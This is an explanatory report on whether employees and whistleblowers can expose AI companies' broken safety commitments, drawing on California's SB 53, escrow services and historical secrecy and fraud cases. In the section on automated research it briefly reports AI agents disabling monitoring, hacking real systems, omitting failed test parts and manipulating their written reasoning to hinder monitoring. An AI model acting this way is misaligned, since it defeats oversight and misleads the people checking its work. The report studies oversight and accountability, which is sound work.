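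Few Manhattan Project workers knew what the project was for. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, construction workers and low-level engineers usually had red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Leading scientists had white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Some of them had low clearances, while some scientists and officials elsewhere knew the purpose, so the number who knew was probably in the low thousands, or a few percent of the peak workforce. Shapin notes in *Loose Talk* that the army also restricted what many of the elite scientists knew about the bomb's design and fuel.

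The Manhattan Project never employed more than about 125,000 people at once, so Wellerstein's estimate implies that workers had left their jobs roughly 360,000 times by August 1945. They had many chances to talk, but most had little to reveal, and the bombing of Hiroshima still shocked the public. Staff turnover may likewise fail to expose what AI companies do, because former employees who saw only part of a project can't describe all of it.

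The secrecy failed against spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb's design, and Fuchs did not confess until 1950. Compartmentalization had kept hundreds of thousands of workers ignorant, but it could not stop people who needed the information for their jobs from passing it on. So a rival government learned the secret while it was still being kept from the American public. An AI company could likewise lose its technical secrets to a competitor while the public learned nothing about its broken promises.

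The comparison is imperfect because the army censored mail at Los Alamos, fenced off the sites and guarded them around the clock, and many of those who knew the secret wanted the bomb built before Germany had one. AI employees live in ordinary cities and can contact a journalist from home. But the Soviet Union hid an illegal biological weapons program for more than a decade in peacetime, so a large secret can be kept without a war. AI companies may also have less to hide. A company that skipped a test has to conceal one fact about a publicly known project, whereas Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, had to conceal an entire industry.

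Even Los Alamos could not fully compartmentalize its work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists with white badges discussed the whole project, because they could not solve the hardest problems otherwise. OpenAI's staff similarly complained that tenting slowed their work. Companies that need researchers to cooperate will probably leave some people with a broad view of the work, and those people are the most likely witnesses.

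### When nobody has all the pieces

Compartmentalization can also leave a breach with no witness at all, even if employees between them know everything needed to prove it. Imagine a company that has promised to finish its biology tests before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model. Three employees know the following:

| Employee | Knows | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who manages access to models | 60 researchers got "Kestrel" on March 3 | That testing was unfinished |
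| Ben, who runs biology tests | The tests on "Build 14" ended on March 9 | That Build 14 is Kestrel, or that researchers already had it |
| Chloe, who works on policy | The company promised to test first | Either date |

The company broke its promise for six days. Ana thinks she carried out a routine release, and Ben thinks he finished early. Chloe could tell the public in good faith that she knows of no violation. If the three talked, they might discover the violation, but the need-to-know rule forbids it, and because of the two code names, Ana and Ben might not even realize they work on the same model.

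Modest restrictions on information can greatly reduce the number of witnesses. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and 10% of them know each of the three facts. If that knowledge is spread at random, about two people know all three (2,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the company halves each group to 5%, the expected number falls to 0.25, so there is probably no witness. In practice, managers tend to know several of the facts at once. That makes a witness more likely, but the witness may be the person who approved the early release.

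The problem is smaller when a model goes on public sale, because Ben could then see the release date in the news and read the promise on the company's website without anyone's help. It is much more serious for promises about internal deployment, because the company may keep the date, the model's name and the list of users secret.

### Holding reports until they match

One proposed remedy is an information escrow, a trusted third party that holds a report and passes it on only under conditions the reporter has chosen. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) analyzes a version for accusations, in which the escrow passes on a report once someone else makes a claim against the same person. The paper discusses several uses, including reporting sexual harassment and corporate and public whistleblowing.

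Psst.org, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs such a service for technology and government workers. TIME reported that when it opened its online "safe" in January 2025, users could speak to a lawyer immediately or ask that nothing happen unless another person raised similar concerns. If both people then agree, Psst puts them in touch. Its cofounder, Jennifer Gibson, wants to solve the "first mover problem", in which several employees share a worry but each waits for somebody else to speak.

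Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which has worked on the technology with Psst, describes four steps. Someone submits a report, and the system verifies that they are an insider. It then encrypts the report so nobody can read it too early. When enough others have submitted reports about the same company and subject, the system unlocks them all.

This works well for people who each know about the same misconduct. It does much less for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because none of them has a complaint to submit. The Global Investigative Journalism Network notes that Psst accepts even small disclosures, so Ben might mention that he felt rushed. But a report about rushed biology tests and a report about model access could seem unrelated, and encryption would stop anyone from comparing them and noticing that the dates conflict. An escrow for safety commitments would need to ask every user the same factual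 questions, such as which version they worked on and when, and compare the answers automatically.

An escrow also needs enough witnesses. Suppose eight employees know of a breach and each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone. The chance that at least one does is about 34%. If an escrow that requires two reports makes each employee four times as likely to report, the chance of getting at least two reports is about 50%. With only three witnesses, that chance falls to about 10%, compared with 14% for at least one report without the escrow. These percentages are invented, but they show that an escrow helps least where compartmentalization has left few witnesses. Offering to release a single report after a year, with the employee's consent, would reduce the problem.

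Psst's record is still thin. It received a "steady stream of submissions" in its first few weeks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In August 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst had five employees, who matched reports themselves while the organization developed an algorithm to do it. Psst says it helped three former employees of The Knot, a wedding website, whose accusations of fraud against the company appeared in the New Yorker. It also belonged to a network that supported former tech workers who alleged in the Washington Post that their employers had compromised users' safety. These cases suggest that Psst can help people speak as a group, but as far as is publicly known, it has not yet combined separate reports into proof that a frontier AI company broke a safety commitment. Because Psst works in confidence,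 it may have had successes that it can't disclose and outsiders can't count.

### Research that no human watches

AI agents now do much of the work that employees would once have done and could later have described. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that, as of mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, in which it might achieve much more or much less than a person would. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, incorrectly described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

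Running time is quite useful for counting witnesses. If agents account for about three quarters of the hours that people and agents work combined, people cannot be watching all of that work closely. Some researchers run four or more agents at once. Suppose an agent prepares a safety test overnight, finds that part of it doesn't work, and leaves that part out. The researcher sees a finished set of scores in the morning. A human colleague doing the same work would have known about the omission and could have told someone.

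People still take part in the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, though someone who intervenes once in a long task doesn't necessarily see everything the agent did. OpenAI also says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Automation therefore threatens to remove more of the people who know how thoroughly a company tested than of the people who know whether it decided to pause.

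Automation may also leave employees with a more fragmented view of the company's work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels for technical help. Researchers presumably got faster answers from agents, but they had fewer conversations in which an engineer from one team learns what has gone wrong in another.

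Agents leave records that can be more complete than anyone's memory. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs, which could preserve evidence of an event that no person saw. An employee with access to those logs could become a better witness than any member of the old team. But the company decides who gets access. Its plan also includes searching for concerning behavior by employees, so the system might flag someone piecing together evidence of a breach from other teams' files.

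The logs may also become harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Kahn reported that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning down. An employee who read the entire log could then see what an agent did but might not be able to tell why it left out a test.

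## Would the law protect an employee who reports a broken promise?

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary safety commitment is usually not illegal. But since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so employees there can report many broken promises to the government as violations of law. Employees who tell the public still have little or no protection.

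### The gap before 2026

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the think tank LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for these companies' staff. An employer may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, but doesn't have to be right.

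Before 2026, skipping a safety test usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 did not protect an employee who reported it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it "highly uncertain" that even this was illegal. An employee fired for reporting it to the government in confidence might have had no legal remedy.

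Trade secret law posed a similar problem. Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who used confidential test results to show that a company had broken a purely voluntary promise could not count on this protection.

### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

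California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The term means a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. Other companies have probably met them since with newer models, but developers often keep their computing figures secret, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

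The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the risks of internal use. The law doesn't require a pause trigger, but a company that writes one into its framework has to follow it. If a company fails to follow its framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

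SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it is managing that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company Bullock and Arnold imagined would now probably be breaking the law.

Many promises still fall outside SB 53. The duty applies to the framework the law requires, but a company may publish others, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework and a separate Frontier Governance Framework written with such laws in mind. If a promise appears only in a blog post, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule did when the company announced it, breaking it may not be a violation. The 2023 pledge of computing power would be even harder to bring under the law. But if a company falsely claimed it had paused a dangerous training run, an employee could argue that the statement itself was illegal.

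A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. The public version can therefore be out of date for up to 30 days, and an employee who relied on it might report a breach of a rule that the company had already dropped.

It is still unclear how strictly California will interpret the frameworks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex and had violated SB 53. In February, Nolan (2026) described the allegation as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. An employee who agreed with the Midas Project would have needed only reasonable cause for that belief to be protected, not proof of a violation. The same standard would probably protect someone who reported a breach based on a defensible but mistaken reading of an ambiguous threshold.

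### Who counts as a "covered employee"

SB 53's own whistleblower section protects only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

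An evaluator who tests for bioweapons risks almost certainly qualifies for protection. Other staff are less certain to qualify. LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone working on information security, since thieves might steal a model, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which reading applies. An earlier draft of the bill would have protected employees and contractors of frontier companies generally. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

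A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If the employee later sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

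Other employees don't need this section to report a broken framework commitment. Because the breach violates state law, section 1102.5 protects them, and SB 53 explicitly preserves that protection. This matters because many potential witnesses don't work on safety. The engineer who gave researchers early access to a model and the researcher who saw colleagues ignore an alarm can both report what happened, provided the framework prohibited it. Winshell's criticism is therefore stronger for warnings about danger than for reports of broken promises.

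If a danger breaks no law, even covered employees must meet a high threshold to be protected for reporting it. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a bioweapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would a cyberattack of any size if a person directed the model to carry it out.

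Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. The attack was of a kind that SB 53 mentions, but it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted $1 billion in damage. The employee would have been much safer reporting that OpenAI had omitted a safeguard its framework required, if they knew of such an omission.

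Neither section protects contractors or the staff of outside testing organizations, though LawAI thinks long-term contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Some of the people left out may know a lot, such as the outside red teamers who spent months testing GPT-4o. California's protections also apply only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London would normally have to rely on British law.

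### Internal channels and company rules

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report violations and catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also inform its officers and directors of all reports at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. This could stop a manager from suppressing a complaint about a skipped test. It also makes more officers and directors aware of the alleged breach, and any of them could later become a witness.

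Employees need only "good faith" to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who knows only part of a story and acts on a hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no clear claim if the company identified and punished them. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who had made a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

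A large developer that breaches its safety framework violates SB 53, so its internal channel must accept a covered employee's report of the breach, even if the company's whistleblowing policy doesn't count it as reportable. A policy can go further by covering promises made outside the framework, or by allowing informal inquiries, as Anthropic's does, but the policy is itself a promise that outsiders can't easily check.

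Companies can also discourage reports through contracts. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, even using only public facts, by threatening them with the loss of equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would remove them from future contracts. The affair helped prompt the Right to Warn letter a few weeks later. SB 53 now bars companies from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. But an agreement can still forbid an employee from giving confidential information to a journalist.

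### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will impose framework duties similar to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies detailed whistleblower requirements in California's law and in an Illinois bill then awaiting the governor's signature, but not in the RAISE Act. New York employees can instead rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to the public even when nobody has broken the law.

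The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Several companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance, and signatories agree to adopt and follow a safety framework. Breaking the framework would not automatically violate the Act, but an employee could report the breach as evidence of a violation. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025.

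Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, and sometimes people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act within the required time or the danger to the public is imminent. On paper, that makes it much more useful for public verification than California's law. But the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but section 1102.5 protects reports about American law, so the engineer would be safer reporting to an American agency if the same act also violated SB 53.

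The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach California's threshold or involve a violation of law. Employees could not sign these rights away. According to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, but by June 2026 the Senate had only sent the bill to a committee. That month Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors.

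That would help an employee who knew that a model was dangerous. It might do less for one who knew only that the company had skipped a test, because without the test nobody may have evidence of a specific danger. To report the omission safely, that employee would need a law that requires the test.

Two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers nationwide to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The draft would prohibit retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI laws, though Future of Privacy Forum notes that it lacks California's requirement for an anonymous internal channel. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate model development, which could suspend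 SB 53's framework duties. Californian employees could then report breaches of the federal duty instead, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. By late August, neither this draft nor Grassley's proposal had become law.

### An evaluator who knows about a skipped test

Suppose Maya tests models for biological risks at a large developer in San Francisco. Her company's published framework requires a particular test before any release. She knows that the company released a model without it, and she has messages in which her manager cancels the test. She is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53, which makes her case about as strong as any. How well the law protects her still depends on whom she tells:

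| Whom Maya tells | Does California law protect her? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or the company's anonymous channel | Yes | Nothing, unless the company or someone else discloses it |
| The Attorney General or a federal agency | Yes | Nothing at first, and perhaps nothing later |
| A member of Congress | Uncertain, because a "federal authority" may not include one | Whatever the member reveals |
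| An outside evaluation group | No | Whatever the group can publish |
| A journalist, or the public directly | No | Her allegation, and any evidence she provides |

If her company had promised the test only in a blog post, she would also lose most of the protection in the first two rows. She could still try to show that the company had misled the public, or that skipping the test created a catastrophic danger. If she were a contractor, neither California provision would protect her from losing the work.

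After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group, LawAI's Charlie Bullock said he knew of no law that protected such a disclosure and that it "probably shouldn't be" protected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). In 2025, Bullock and Arnold argued that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

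That is a good reason not to protect everything an employee might publish, but it hardly applies to revealing only that Maya's company skipped a test. Lawmakers could protect public statements about whether and when a company ran a promised test, while keeping the contents of the test secret.

Under current law, Maya's safest route outside the company is the Attorney General, who can start from her messages and demand more documents. Nolan reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026. Such an investigation could produce much better evidence than a newspaper article based on one anonymous source.

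But the public may never hear about it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to lawmakers, the governor or other agencies, but does not have to publish them. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that anonymizes and combines information from the warnings it has reviewed. The annual report might show that employees had reported several violations without revealing that one concerned Maya's company.

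The state can make its findings public by suing. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging among other things that the company's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. If courts accept that breaking a safety promise can violate such general laws, section 1102.5 could protect employees who report broken promises that were made outside any framework.

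*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit draws on information OpenAI itself published, including its admission that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Employees may also have helped the state in confidence, but outsiders can't tell. Confidential reports can still deter companies from breaking promises, because managers who cancel a test can't be sure that nobody will report them. But the deterrent is limited, because a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

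## How often do insiders expose hidden violations in other fields?

California's protections for AI employees are less than a year old, so it's too early to know how often staff will report a broken promise. Other fields have longer records, and most of them are discouraging. Employees were the first to expose about one in eight known frauds at large American companies, and most frauds probably never come to light. Insiders revealed the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program only after it had run for 16 years. Engineers at Volkswagen knew for about nine years that the company's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but outsiders detected the cheating before any insider reported it.

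### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who first exposed fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with lawsuits in which shareholders accuse a company of misleading them. Law firms file these almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so few major frauds become public without one. They kept companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. Companies almost always settled without admitting anything, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

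For each case, they searched about 800 news articles on average to find who had started the exposure. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

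| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

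Employees were the largest group, but outsiders started five out of six of these exposures. The employees' share of all 216 cases was 12%. Their real contribution was probably larger, because some journalists and analysts may have had secret tips from insiders, and Dyck and colleagues could not always tell when they had.

The same data suggest that many employees know about frauds they don't report. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in other industries. A federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and health care companies get much of their revenue from the government. If the reward explains the difference, employees in other industries must often have known about fraud and kept quiet. Legal protection seems to have mattered less. Congress gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation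 in 2002, but the economists found no evidence that it had any effect, although their data ended two years later.

### The frauds that nobody found

A list of known frauds can't show how many others stayed hidden. The same economists estimated this number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another fraud like Enron's. Journalists, investors and short sellers also examined these companies much more closely.

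*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared the frauds that came to light at former Andersen clients with those at other companies. It counted only frauds that began before the scandal, when nobody could have behaved better in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

Dyck said there was "three times as much detected fraud" at Andersen's former clients, which faced extra scrutiny, as at other companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then normal scrutiny caught only about a third of the companies that committed fraud. For example, if fraud came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, then 3% of the other companies must have committed fraud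 too, and only a third of those were caught.

The study's four measures of fraud gave detection rates between 29% and 52%. The economists' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen had attracted dishonest clients, which would make the method exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. On eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud, which is harder to believe. If the scrutiny missed some, the true detection rate is even lower than a third.

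Together, the two studies suggest that employees start the public exposure of about 4% of all frauds, if they start it in 12% of known cases and only a third of all cases become known. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the studies define fraud somewhat differently.

The AI industry had a small version of the Andersen experiment in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also hacked real systems. Normal scrutiny had missed those incidents. Nobody knows what a similar search for broken commitments would find.

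### Tips that rarely reach the public

Employees appear much more effective in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of the cases, twice their share in the 2010 study.

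The main reason for the difference is that ACFE studies fraud against the employer, such as a manager who sends the company fake invoices. The company is the victim and wants to know, so an employee can tell a supervisor, as tipsters who didn't use a formal hotline most often did. The news sometimes reached the police too, but someone alerted the media in only 1% of cases. Dyck and colleagues instead studied companies that had allegedly deceived their shareholders, so the alleged culprits were often senior managers.

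A broken safety commitment could be of either kind. If an engineer skips a test without telling anyone, the company's leaders may be glad to hear about it, so ACFE's figures give some reason for optimism. If the leaders themselves decided to skip the test, the 2010 study is the better guide.

### Citizens who report treaty violations

Arms control experts have long wondered whether ordinary people could help enforce treaties through "societal verification", in which citizens and scientists report violations by their own government. Their reports would add to what satellites and official inspectors can find. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted disarmament treaties to require every country to pass a law making such reports a right and a duty. Scientists seemed especially useful because they might notice when colleagues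 stopped publishing or moved to a laboratory whose purpose was unexplained.

Rotblat wanted such a law because governments tend to treat these reports as treason. In 1929 the German magazine *Die Weltbühne* revealed that Germany was secretly developing military aircraft, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The report was true, and a German court sent the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for betraying military secrets.

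A more recent case shows how a report can guide inspectors. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the following February and saw a plant for enriching uranium. It is still unclear whether the exiles learned of the site from people inside Iran or from a foreign intelligence service, but their source hardly mattered once inspectors had seen the plant themselves.

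### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union's biological weapons program is the clearest case of insiders eventually exposing a huge treaty violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but included no inspections. In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organization for making medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which helped disguise its main purpose. According to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its height, and the whole program, including the military's own laboratories, about twice as many.

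Western governments had suspicions, particularly after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The argument lasted for over a decade because the evidence from outside, though real, could not settle it.

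In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He said the Soviet biological weapons program was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought, and that it had developed antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Biopreparat had by then existed for 16 years, and none of its other leading scientists had given the West a comparable account. The British and American governments did not tell the public at first, but pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private.

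The pressure led to an inspection in January 1991, when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. Alibek, who helped organize the Soviet side, later described how staff had cleaned out the laboratories and used up the visitors' time with long speeches and meals. The experts still found a chamber apparently designed for testing explosives that spread germs. At another site, an employee let slip that staff were working with smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world, both elsewhere, had permission to keep. The visitors left convinced that the program was offensive, but their hosts denied it and offered other explanations for everything the visitors had found.

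Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. He added that the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox as a weapon and built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could produce hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime. Earlier that year, Russian president Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. American experts later visited the Stepnogorsk plant, which by then belonged to independent Kazakhstan, and saw its giant fermentation tanks. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so nobody has checked some of Alibek's claims, including his claim that scientists had tried to combine smallpox with Ebola, which many experts doubt.

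The inspectors needed Pasechnik to tell them which institutes to visit and what to look for, and their inspections meant that his story did not depend on his word alone. Confirming a warning is harder at an AI company. A fermentation tank is difficult to hide and stays in place for years, whereas a test that never ran leaves only a gap in records that the company controls.

The case also shows that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret. Soviet employees faced much worse than AI employees do, since they could rarely travel and risked execution for treason. A Californian company probably couldn't keep 30,000 people quiet for 16 years, but it wouldn't have to, because a broken safety commitment would probably have closer to 30 witnesses.

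### Twitter's promises to a regulator

Peiter Zatko's disclosures about Twitter concern commitments that are closer to a safety framework. After hackers gained control of accounts, Twitter settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, in 2011. It accepted a consent order, a binding agreement that required it to run a comprehensive security program and barred it for 20 years from misleading users about security. An outside assessor had to review the program every two years for the first ten years.

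Zatko, a famous hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. The company fired him in January 2022. That July he told the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department that Twitter had never complied with the order and was not on track to do so. He said about half the staff had access to sensitive live systems and that thousands of company laptops lacked basic protection. The press published his allegations in August, and he testified to the Senate in September. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance.

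Zatko was an unusually well-placed witness because he had the authority to examine the whole security program, knew what the order required, and could supply internal documents. A former Twitter engineer later supported some of his claims, telling regulators that engineers could still post from any user's account. But Zatko's claim that Twitter had never complied covered a decade, and he had worked there for only 14 months. No regulator is publicly known to have confirmed that claim. The order's wording made the claim hard to confirm, because lawyers can argue for years about whether a security program is "comprehensive". They could argue in the same way about whether an AI company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

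In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for a narrower violation. It had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security purposes, a practice Twitter itself disclosed in 2019. This violation was easier to prove because the practice contradicted a specific promise, so nobody needed to judge the quality of an entire program.

If Zatko was right, the outside assessments should have revealed most of what he described. He told senators that the FTC in effect let companies grade their own homework. His disclosures came 11 years after the order, so anyone relying on the assessments until then would have had no warning.

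### Volkswagen's engineers

The Volkswagen case shows that a group of employees can stay silent for years about a plainly illegal deception. In 2006, the company's engineers realized that their new diesel engine could not meet American pollution limits at an acceptable cost. They designed software that detected when a car was in an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

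Some engineers objected at the time. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, a manager decided to go ahead and told the people in the meeting not to get caught. About 40 employees later deleted records as the investigation advanced, according to the same document. Some of them may not have known about the software from the beginning, but several company engineers did, and none is known to have told a regulator or journalist before outsiders became suspicious.

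Those outsiders were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and assumed that the American versions were. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who used portable equipment to measure emissions from three cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens. Both had passed the standard laboratory test, but one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit on the road. The researchers published their results in May 2014.

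Volkswagen spent more than a year giving regulators false technical explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company confessed two weeks later, after the authorities had threatened not to approve its new models. The employee helped end the deception, but only after outsiders had discovered the problem and questioned the company about it.

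The university's engineers succeeded because anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it. If Volkswagen had kept its diesels on a private test track, its own engineers' silence might have protected the secret for much longer. People outside AI companies can similarly test a released model, and may find that it does things the system card said it wouldn't, but they can't test a model that only the company's staff can use.

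### Whistleblowers in plans for AI treaties

Several research groups have asked how countries could check each other's compliance with a future AI agreement. They look at whistleblowers and staff interviews alongside technical methods, such as devices that record what AI chips are doing. All of them consider insiders useful, but mainly because insiders are available now.

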